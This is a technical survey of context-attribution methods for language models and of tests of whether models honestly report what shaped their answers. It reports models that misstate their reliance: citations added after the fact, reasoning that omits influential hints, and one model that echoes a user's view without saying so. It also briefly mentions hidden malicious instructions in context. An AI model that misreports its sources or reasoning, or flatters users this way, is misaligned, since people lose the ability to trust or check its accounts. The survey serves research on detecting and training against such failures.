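Deletion tests and edits work best when the tester already suspects which piece of evidence matters. An attribution method instead gives every token, sentence or passage in the input an attribution score, which estimates how much it influenced the answer. High scores can point to a sentence that nobody had thought to delete or edit. If the method scores tokens, a tester can compare the highest-scoring words with those a careful reader would use, as Ray Choudhury and colleagues do with their alignment score.

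Text can influence an answer without supporting it. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish finding the text that caused a statement (contributive attribution) from finding text that supports it (corroborative attribution). Citations written by a model are usually corroborative. Suppose a passage says that Strauss was born in Germany and moved to the United States, and a model misreads the sentence about the move and answers that he was born in the United States. No sentence supports that answer, but a contributive method could still identify the one the model misread.

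### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion replaces one token with a neutral one, such as a mask, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Leave-one-out does the same by deleting a whole sentence or passage. For answer a, question q and context c, the score of part i is

sᵢ = log P(a | q, c) − log P(a | q, c without part i).

If deleting a passage lowers the probability of "Germany" from 0.8 to 0.1, the passage scores log 8, or about 2.1. A negative score means the part made the answer less likely.

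Each score requires another run of the model, so scoring long contexts takes a lot of computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to approximate leave-one-out with less computation, including running a smaller model in place of the one under study. The smaller the substitute, the less closely its scores match those of the original model. A deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

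### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a network's output changes when each input number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the inputs, but they can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though x accounts for the entire rise.

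Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, as it should. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Programs replace the integral with an average over evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the right value, and they advise checking this each time.

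Integrated gradients produces one score for every number in a token's vector, so researchers must choose how to combine these into one score per token. Adding them preserves completeness. Adding their absolute values or taking the length of the vector of scores does not, because both discard the signs. For example, if a token's vector has two entries that score +0.3 and −0.3, the sum is 0 but the sum of absolute values is 0.6. Two studies that use integrated gradients can therefore rank the same tokens differently if they combine the scores differently.

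The other choice is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for text, while others use mask or padding tokens. A vector of zeros doesn't represent a word, and neither do most points between it and a real word's vector, so the network has to process inputs unlike any it saw in training.

The case for the straight path is mathematical. Among methods that follow a single path, only the one using the straight path always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives further derivations, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. These proofs do not show that integrated gradients is the best method for a given question.

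### Attention weights

Attention weights are an incomplete measure of how much each part of the input influenced the answer. At each layer, a transformer updates a token's vector using a weighted average of information from other tokens, and attention weights are the weights in that average. But attention is only one of the routes by which an input affects an output, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised about earlier networks. A weight also measures how much one position draws on another, not whether that information favours the answer. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "Germany" also contains information from other words, so a weight on that position doesn't measure the influence of "Germany" alone.

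Experiments support the objection. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged attention over all heads and layers, the scores came close to those of their own method on Llama-3-8B but were poor on Phi-3-mini. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared attention with leave-one-out scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Among five open models, one model's average attention typically explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in another's leave-one-out scores. Since attention patterns were very similar across these models, a model's own attention is unlikely to explain much more of the variation in its own scores. The results also depend on how the weights are combined, since average attention was almost unrelated to attention rollout, which traces the weights through successive layers.

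### ContextCite

Instead of deleting one sentence at a time, ContextCite deletes many at random and works out afterwards which ones mattered. It has four steps:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences, and draw random vectors v of zeros and ones, where 1 means keep the source and 0 means delete it. Each source has an even chance of staying.
2. For each vector, compute the probability f(v) that the model gives its original answer, and convert it to g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but g(v) can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
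3. Fit b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ to the values of g(v) by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. Use wᵢ as the score of source i.

The penalty works well because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of the d sources matter, the number of random deletions needed grows roughly as k log d. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 deletions to score the 98 sentences of a text about Antarctica, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

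With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. In tests where the model followed malicious instructions hidden in its context, ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time.

A linear model assumes that effects add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail when several sources repeat the same information, because the answer then changes only if all of them are deleted. They suggest setting aside a few random deletions to check the linear model's predictions.

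### Two passages that both state the answer

Suppose passages A and B both say that Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters*, and a model with no other information about the manuscript is asked which museum displays it. Let v(S) be 1 if the model answers correctly given the set of passages S, and 0 otherwise. Then v is 0 with no passages and 1 with A, B or both. Leave-one-out gives A a score of v({A, B}) − v({B}) = 1 − 1 = 0, and B also gets 0. Judging by these scores, neither passage mattered, although the model needed at least one of them to answer correctly.

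Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by adding the passages one at a time and averaging over every possible order. Each passage gets credit for the change it makes when it arrives. If A comes first, A gets 1 and B gets 0, and if B comes first, the credits are reversed. The average is 1/2 each. For n passages in a set N, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

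The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before i. The scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is 1 here.

However, a Shapley value of 1/2 is ambiguous. If A and B were two hops of a chain and the model needed both, whichever was added second would get all the credit, and each would again average 1/2. Leave-one-out can distinguish the two cases.

| What the model needs | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley value, A and B |
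|---|---|---|
| Either passage | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both passages | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Only A | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

A linear fit like ContextCite's, applied to v without the penalty, also gives each passage 1/2 in the first two rows. In the first row, it predicts 0.25 with no passages, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, but the true values are 0, 1 and 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with results, which would reveal the problem.

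Others think duplicates should score zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of the input by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the context gives. Exact duplicates therefore both score zero, which the team considers correct because repeating a passage should not make it look more important. But in the team's own illustration, two people give someone the same directions to a café, and the first gets the credit while the second gets almost none, though the formula would give both zero.

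A score of zero correctly indicates that removing that passage alone would not change the answer, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the answer came from the context at all.

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every subset of the passages or sentences, which means 1,024 subsets for ten passages and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. In practice, testers sample a limited number of orders in which to add them. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that some combinations may look very different from the training data. They show that integrated gradients, their own method, can disagree with Shapley values even though both are complete and treat identical inputs equally. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly. They consider the choice between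 these results somewhat subjective.

### Testing the scores themselves

Since methods disagree, testers need a way to compare them. Most tests check whether the scores predict what happens when parts of the input disappear:

- Comprehensiveness is P(a | full input) − P(a | input without the k highest-scoring parts). A large value means that the method found parts the model needed.
- Sufficiency is P(a | full input) − P(a | only the k highest-scoring parts). Here a small value is better, because it means that those parts are enough by themselves.
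- The top-k log-probability drop is comprehensiveness with log P in place of P.
- The linear datamodelling score takes random deletions, predicts the effect of each by adding the scores of the parts that remain, and calculates the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means that the predictions are in exactly the right order.

With the duplicate passages, the top-1 drop is zero whichever passage a method ranks first, so the top-k drop shows that the context mattered only if k is at least 2. For the linear datamodelling score, Shapley values predict 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 for the four possible subsets, and the actual results are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a rank correlation of 0.82. Leave-one-out predicts 0 for all four, so its correlation is undefined.

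These tests share two weaknesses. First, as with other deletion tests, a probability can fall simply because the input is unfamiliar to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that separated such effects from faults in the model or in the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead. Second, the tests favour methods built on the same kind of deletion. For example, exact leave-one-out has the largest possible top-1 drop by definition.

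Two early studies reached different conclusions about which methods to trust. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared methods on BERT and two older kinds of network. They masked the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens, then the top 20 per cent and so on, and measured how fast performance fell. Gradient-based methods did best overall, ahead of occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME, a forerunner of ContextCite. But the tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews and tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In such tasks a single word, such as "boring", can largely determine the answer.

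Answering a question usually depends on how words in the question relate to words in the passage. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, therefore tested whether attribution scores could predict how a model responds to realistic edits. One HotpotQA question required comparing two films, both described as documentaries, and a RoBERTa model correctly answered yes. Integrated gradients gave both occurrences of "documentary" high scores, which suggested that the model had compared them. But the model still answered yes when the researchers changed one or both to "romance".

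The team used sets of edits like this to find out how the model behaved, then tested whether scores on the unedited question alone could predict that behaviour. Scores for pairs of tokens predicted it better than scores for single tokens. The best method applied integrated gradients to the attention links between tokens, one layer at a time. In the film example, it gave high scores to links with the question and low scores to "documentary". This looked less sensible to a human but matched the model's behaviour. Both studies used small fine-tuned models, so their rankings may not hold for current ones, but the film example still shows that plausible highlights are weak evidence that a model reasoned properly.

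### When the model already knows the answer

A sentence that states a fact already stored in the model's parameters gets a low score, because the model can still produce the answer when the sentence is removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among the unintuitive behaviours of ContextCite. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (July 2026) studied it systematically in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by adding knowledge to models and measuring how the scores changed.

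They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity texts. On multiple-choice questions without context, Llama's accuracy rose from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent, so the models had learned much of what they needed. The team then gave each of 1,987 questions a context of six segments, three from the training texts and three from related texts not used in fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose the segments and joined them into one readable document.

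The study compared four attribution methods:

- ContextCite, with its linear fit to random deletions.
- AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out.
- TracLLM, which repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most promising pieces. It scores a piece by the effect of deleting it or by how much it helps on its own, whichever is larger after weighting.
- TokenShapley, which calculates a type of Shapley value from the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the answer and for the context.

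To check whether a method finds useful segments, Trinh and colleagues measured accuracy instead of the probability of a particular response. Let Acc(full), Acc(none), Acc(top) and Acc(rest) be the original model's accuracy with the full context, no context, only the k highest-scoring segments, and everything except those segments. Then

utility = [Acc(top) − Acc(none)] / [Acc(full) − Acc(none)]

removal impact = [Acc(full) − Acc(rest)] / [Acc(full) − Acc(none)].

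Utility measures sufficiency and removal impact measures necessity. Suppose accuracy is 50 per cent without context, 80 with all of it, 70 with the top segment alone and 74 without that segment. Utility is 20/30, or 0.67, and removal impact is 6/30, or 0.20. The top segment is fairly useful, but the other segments can mostly replace it. The team combines the two measures by taking the square root of their product, which is 0.37 here.

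A separate measure, consistency, compares how a method ranks the segments before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, (1 − ρ) Σ_d ρ^(d−1) A_d, where A_d is the fraction of the top d segments that the two rankings share. With ρ = 0.5, half the weight depends on whether the top segment is the same. The table gives consistency and the combined score for k = 1.

| Method | Consistency: Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Combined score: Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
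|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

TracLLM was best at finding useful segments, but its rankings were among the least stable. On Qwen3 32B, its top three segments alone provided the full benefit of the context (utility 1.00), but deleting them removed only 44 per cent of that benefit, so the remaining segments must have contained much of the same information. The Llama figures are less precise than they look. For three of the four methods, utility and removal impact are always multiples of 1/8, which would happen if the full context helped the model answer only eight more questions correctly.

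The consistency figures are very low. Two random orderings of six segments would have a consistency of a little over 0.3 on average, so several of the rankings after fine-tuning were almost unrelated to those before it. The scores also fell for the three methods that rely on the probability of the response. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, but its rankings were not much more stable.

Trinh and colleagues consider low consistency a failure, because a segment that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model also knows the fact. But an accurate measure of dependence would also produce low consistency. Once a model can answer without the context, deleting any one segment makes little difference, so all six scores are near zero and their order is mostly noise. Fine-tuning a control model on unrelated text would show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge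 rather than from fine-tuning in general.

The team also tried to use the scores to tell which source the model had used. For questions that a model could answer from memory only after fine-tuning, they labelled each segment as either used from the context or already covered by the weights. With AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment counted as used if it had at least an equal share of the total score. With ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also depended on how well the model could answer without any context. The labels matched the segments' true origins at most 52 per cent of the time, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

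This result is not very surprising, because the true labels record which collection a segment came from, not whether the model relied on it. The fine-tuned model could answer all of these questions without help, so the unfamiliar segments would also tend to get low scores. The experiment still shows that a deletion-based score is not evidence of where the model learned something.

### Whether the low score is an error

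If a model already knows an answer, deleting a passage that supports it may have little effect, so the passage correctly gets a low score. Reading that score as a measure of support is a mistake. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model already knows this, the passage may score close to zero, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would remove the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

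When a model can answer a question from memory, a counterfactual edit to the answer in the passage can help explain why the passage scored low. If the model gives the edited answer, the passage scored low because it agreed with the model's memory. If the model still gives the remembered answer, it is not following the passage. Neither result shows whether the original answer came from the passage or from memory, because both contained it.

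In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare the network's activations with and without the context. They find that the difference depends on whether the document was in the training data, but state that it does not prove which source a particular answer came from.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

Gradients and attention weights are available only to someone who has the model itself. Leave-one-out can work through an online service, but only if the service reveals the probabilities of possible answers. Chlenski and colleagues note that Claude and GPT-5 models do not provide these probabilities. Researchers often study an open model instead and assume that a closed one works in a similar way.

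In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested that assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For each BoolQ question, they measured how strongly a model favoured yes over no, then deleted each sentence of the prompt in turn and recorded the change. They compared every pair of models using r², the share of the variation in one model's figures that a linear function of the other's explains. The median r² was 0.72 for the models' preferences for yes over no, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Models that agree on an answer can therefore depend on different parts of the input.

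Part of the gap arises because the models usually agree on whether the answer is yes or no, which raises r² for predictions even if they differ in how confident they are. When the correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for deletions, and they were about equal when it was no. When the team kept only questions that both models got right, the models agreed more on deletions than on predictions. The modest agreement on deletions is the finding that matters for explanation, and measurement noise cannot account for it, since repeated measurements of the same model agreed at 0.91 or higher.

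An open model can stand in for a closed one more reliably on some questions than on others. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence gave Qwen's answer the most support, it identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63 per cent of the time, and guessing 29 per cent. On the other two thirds of questions, Qwen was right only 47 per cent of the time. These are older models, and the tests covered only tasks with a few fixed answers, so anyone using an open model as a substitute should measure how well it matches the closed one on their own questions.

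In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) study closed models that return only text. They train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to learn which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences. They describe the resulting scores as observational, not causal, so researchers can use high scores to choose which sentences to delete or edit, but they still have to make the change and check whether the answer changes.

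### Attribution through reasoning steps

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can also make a score misleadingly low. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The age depends on a date in the context, but the model can work it out from its own previous sentence, so deleting the date from the context while keeping that sentence may have no effect.

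*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that includes the prompt's indirect influence through the model's reasoning. For each sentence the model generates, CAGE scores the influence of every earlier sentence in the prompt and the output. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. To find a prompt sentence's total influence on the answer, it multiplies the scores along each path between them and adds the results. Suppose an answer depends 80 per cent on a reasoning step and 20 per cent on prompt sentence B, and the step depends 75 per cent on prompt sentence A and 25 per cent on B. The score of A is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the score of B is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Counting only direct influence would give A a score of 0. If M is the matrix of direct scores, M(I − M)⁻¹ gives the totals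 for all sentences at once.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, they measured the share of relevant sentences that received a fair portion of the credit. CAGE raised this share by 40 per cent on average and by 134 per cent at most, from 0.20 to 0.46. It also beat direct scores in every deletion test of faithfulness. However, CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which hides any sentence that counted against the answer, and it multiplies along the chain, which assumes that influence combines linearly. Walker and Ewetz therefore present the graph as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not as a description of the network's computation.

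## Checking the model's own account of what it used

A simpler way to find out what a model used is to ask it. Many systems already attach citations or write out their reasoning without being asked. Reading these accounts requires neither access to the model's internals nor extra runs. But the accounts are also generated text, and they can be wrong even when the answer is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats plausibility and faithfulness as separate qualities because people may find an explanation convincing even when it does not reflect the model's computation.

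### Support and dependence

A cited passage can support an answer that did not depend on it, as in the earlier example about the capital of Germany.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. They took answers containing a value, such as a date, that also appeared in the passages, changed the value throughout the passages and asked again. If the model gave the new value, they counted the answer as coming from the passages, and if it repeated the old one, as coming from memory. Between 1.2 per cent (Qwen2.5-0.5B) and 15.7 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) of the answers they could classify came from memory. The rate also depends on the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 per cent when dates moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 per cent when they moved by 120 to 200 years.

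The presence of a citation did not help show whether an answer came from memory or from the context. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the context. Qwen2.5-14B's answers were more informative in about a quarter of cases, where they gave the value in the passage, followed by the value from memory and a comment that the source seemed wrong.

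Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard program for judging whether one text implies another. It did no better than chance at telling answers based on memory apart from answers based on the context, on any of the six models. This result is weaker evidence against checks of support than it seems. Because of the edit, no cited passage contained the remembered value, so a good checker should have caught the answers based on memory, but this one missed the changed dates. In ordinary use, the passages are unedited and will often agree with what the model remembers. When they do, even a perfect check of support would pass both kinds of answer.

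### Citations added after the fact

A model may write its answer first and then attach a citation to whatever passage looks suitable, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this in three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The tester copies four consecutive words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite, and runs the model again.
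3. If the matching sentence in the new answer cites the altered passage, the tester counts the citation as unfaithful.

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

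The share of citations that moved in this way was 14.0 and 14.8 per cent on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1 per cent on a third, and 2.9 per cent on questions about web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan added a control to the original test. They ran the model on the same context without the planted words and subtracted the rate at which it still cited the passage. In the main test this rate is always zero, because removing the words restores the original context and the model, which always picks the most probable token, repeats its original answer. The control matters more when the tester plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. In that case, all of the answers cited the passage somewhere even without the planted words, so the 79 to 90 per cent that did so after planting cannot be read as a rate of unfaithfulness.

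The same study compared the model with three search agents that other teams had built from it, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Two showed no detectable difference from the model in how often their citations moved. The third, R-Search, was 3.0 percentage points worse on the web questions and not significantly different elsewhere. The study would almost certainly have detected an improvement of about seven points, but it might have missed a smaller one. The agents had been trained to run their own searches, but in this test they had to work from fixed passages.

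The original citation may have been faithful even if the citation later moves, since the model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction to use the passages. The one-in-seven figure is therefore best read as a measure of how easily matching words can redirect a citation.

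*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) suggests why matching words have this effect. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to cite. When the document and the question both mentioned Uganda, for example, an early layer marked the name in the document, and the mark carried over to the name in the question. Changing the activation at the name in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation at the answer itself was not among those that mattered most.

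Strengthening the components involved by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Citing therefore seems to be partly separate from answering, at least in this model. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not show how far the two processes overlap.

### Asking what the answer relied on

Citing a source does not normally mean that the answer would have been different without it, so Zhou and colleagues asked models directly what their answers depended on. Each prompt contained a question, a piece of information pointing to an answer, and an instruction to end with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none".

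They checked these statements with the removal test described at the start, which uses four new answers without the information to decide whether it was influential. A model can make two kinds of error, leaving out information that was influential or crediting information that was not. Balanced accuracy gives both equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(credited | influential) + P(not credited | not influential)].

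A model that always credits the information, never does, or does so at random scores 0.50.

In October 2026, the team tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions. Each question came once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows six of them, along with Qwen3-8B before and after the training described below.

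| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

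Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often, but they also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5 mini have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Claude Opus 5.5 mainly fails to credit influential suggestions, while GPT-5 mini mainly credits suggestions that had no influence. A tester should therefore report both error rates. Suggestions influenced only 126 to 396 of about 3,400 responses per model, and the rest of the response rarely disclosed that influence either.

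The models might have interpreted "depend on" more loosely than the team intended. To check this, the team told three open models to name only information without which their answer would have been different. Qwen3-8B still named only about one in five of the suggestions that had influenced its answers. Qwen3-14B named most suggestions, including nearly half of those that had made no difference.

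### Training a model to report its reliance

The team's training method, CREDIT, uses the results of the removal test to correct the model's own statements:

1. The model answers a question with a piece of information present and states what it relied on.
2. Four further answers without the information show whether it was influential.
3. A program replaces the statement with a correct one and leaves the reasoning and the answer as they were.
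4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the corrected response.

The training examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. On 105 new trivia questions with user suggestions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 0.91). Before training, it credited none of the suggestions that had influenced its answers; afterwards, it missed only 14 per cent of them. The rate at which it credited suggestions that had not influenced it rose from 1 to 14 per cent. Its answer accuracy hardly changed. A control model trained on statements belonging to other examples stayed at 0.50, so learning the format was not enough. On the larger set that the frontier models answered, the trained model scored 0.79, higher than any of them.

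Part of this could come from simply crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. That rule works almost perfectly for wrong suggestions, since a model seldom gives the suggested wrong answer on its own, but it gives users no information they can't already see. The harder cases are answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule is at chance because it credits the suggestion every time. On these, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

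Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning did not have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues used an earlier method that inserts a sentence such as "that suggestion is shaping my answer here" into the reasoning of the training examples. After this training, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy was 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in its final statement. The result was nearly the same when the final statement played no part in the training. Someone who read only the final answer would therefore have learned nothing from the acknowledgement.

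CREDIT transferred only partly to kinds of information absent from its training examples. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for an answer tagged as verified in the question's metadata, and from 0.68 to 0.79 for a user who claimed to be an expert. It barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.63, for notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to attribute its answer either to a suggestion or to nothing. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the fully trained model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

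In one of the remaining errors, a tag in the metadata falsely gave Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramón Mercader assassinated. Without the tag, the model answered Leon Trotsky all four times. With it, the model answered Fidel Castro and named the tag as its source in its reasoning, but its final statement was "none". CREDIT corrects only the final statement. After training, the final statement contradicted a draft in the reasoning in 26 per cent of the responses that had a draft, compared with 2 per cent before.

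A correct statement also doesn't prove that the model has insight into its own workings. Among answers that agreed with a suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer ranked a case where the suggestion influenced the answer above one where it didn't 78 per cent of the time. Adding the model's statement raised this to 87 per cent, so the statement is useful, but much of its content can be predicted from the question and the suggested answer alone. For an important answer, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the model again without the information. They estimate that a single rerun would identify influential suggestions with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97.

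### Written reasoning

Reasoning written before an answer, often called a chain of thought, looks like a more direct record of how a model reached the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues drew wide attention to the weaknesses of this reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Hase and Potts put it in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the paper showed that models would interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined. Researchers have since used many versions of their test. They add a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning does not mention it.

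Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, instead altered the reasoning. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including questions about medical abstracts and tables. For each one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed argument for a wrong answer. The team placed this at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They used only cases in which the argument disagreed with the model's original reasoning, and counted a model as faithful if it met three conditions:

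- In the original response, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer agree, or the model openly justifies a change of position.
- The same is true of the response with the inserted argument.
- The inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's further reasoning, its final answer, or both.

Suppose the question is whether *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* came out first, and the inserted argument mixes up the dates and favours *Blind Shaft*. A model that continues the argument and answers *Blind Shaft* is faithful, even though its answer is wrong. It would be unfaithful if it continued the argument but then gave the correct answer, *The Mask of Fu Manchu*, without comment.

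Twelve open models were unfaithful in 49.7 per cent of cases. Qwen3-32B was the most faithful, at 73.3 per cent, and Magistral-Small the least, at 26.1 per cent. Average faithfulness was 24.2 per cent for writing code and 28.1 per cent for mathematics, but 51.7 per cent for the medical abstracts and 70.2 per cent for legal questions. Accuracy and faithfulness were almost unrelated once Han and colleagues allowed for differences between models and tasks.

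Most of the failures behind the 49.7 per cent figure were inconsistencies that appeared only after the insertion. Inconsistencies in the original responses were comparatively rare, so the figure does not mean that half of these models' ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The third condition is also questionable. If a model's response immediately identifies the dates as mixed up and returns to the original conclusion, most people would call that good reasoning, but the formula counts it as unfaithful because neither the reasoning nor the answer has changed position.

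The team also compared versions of the same model. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness from 60.1 to 46.3 per cent in MiMo-7B and from 61.4 to 50.9 per cent in Olmo-3-7B. But MiMo-7B with reinforcement learning alone scored 58.7 per cent, close to the base model's 59.3, so reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In these tests, each model always picked its most probable token. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive, because a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs.

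### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in related cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this test, and Hase and Potts turned the same idea into a training method called counterfactual simulation training. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and record the model's answers with and without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then favours the successful rewrites over the originals.

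In one example, a person asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and did not mention that her opinion had affected its answer. After training, it reasoned that most people would consider this wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Its answer still matched her opinion, but a reader could now tell what it would have answered without that opinion.

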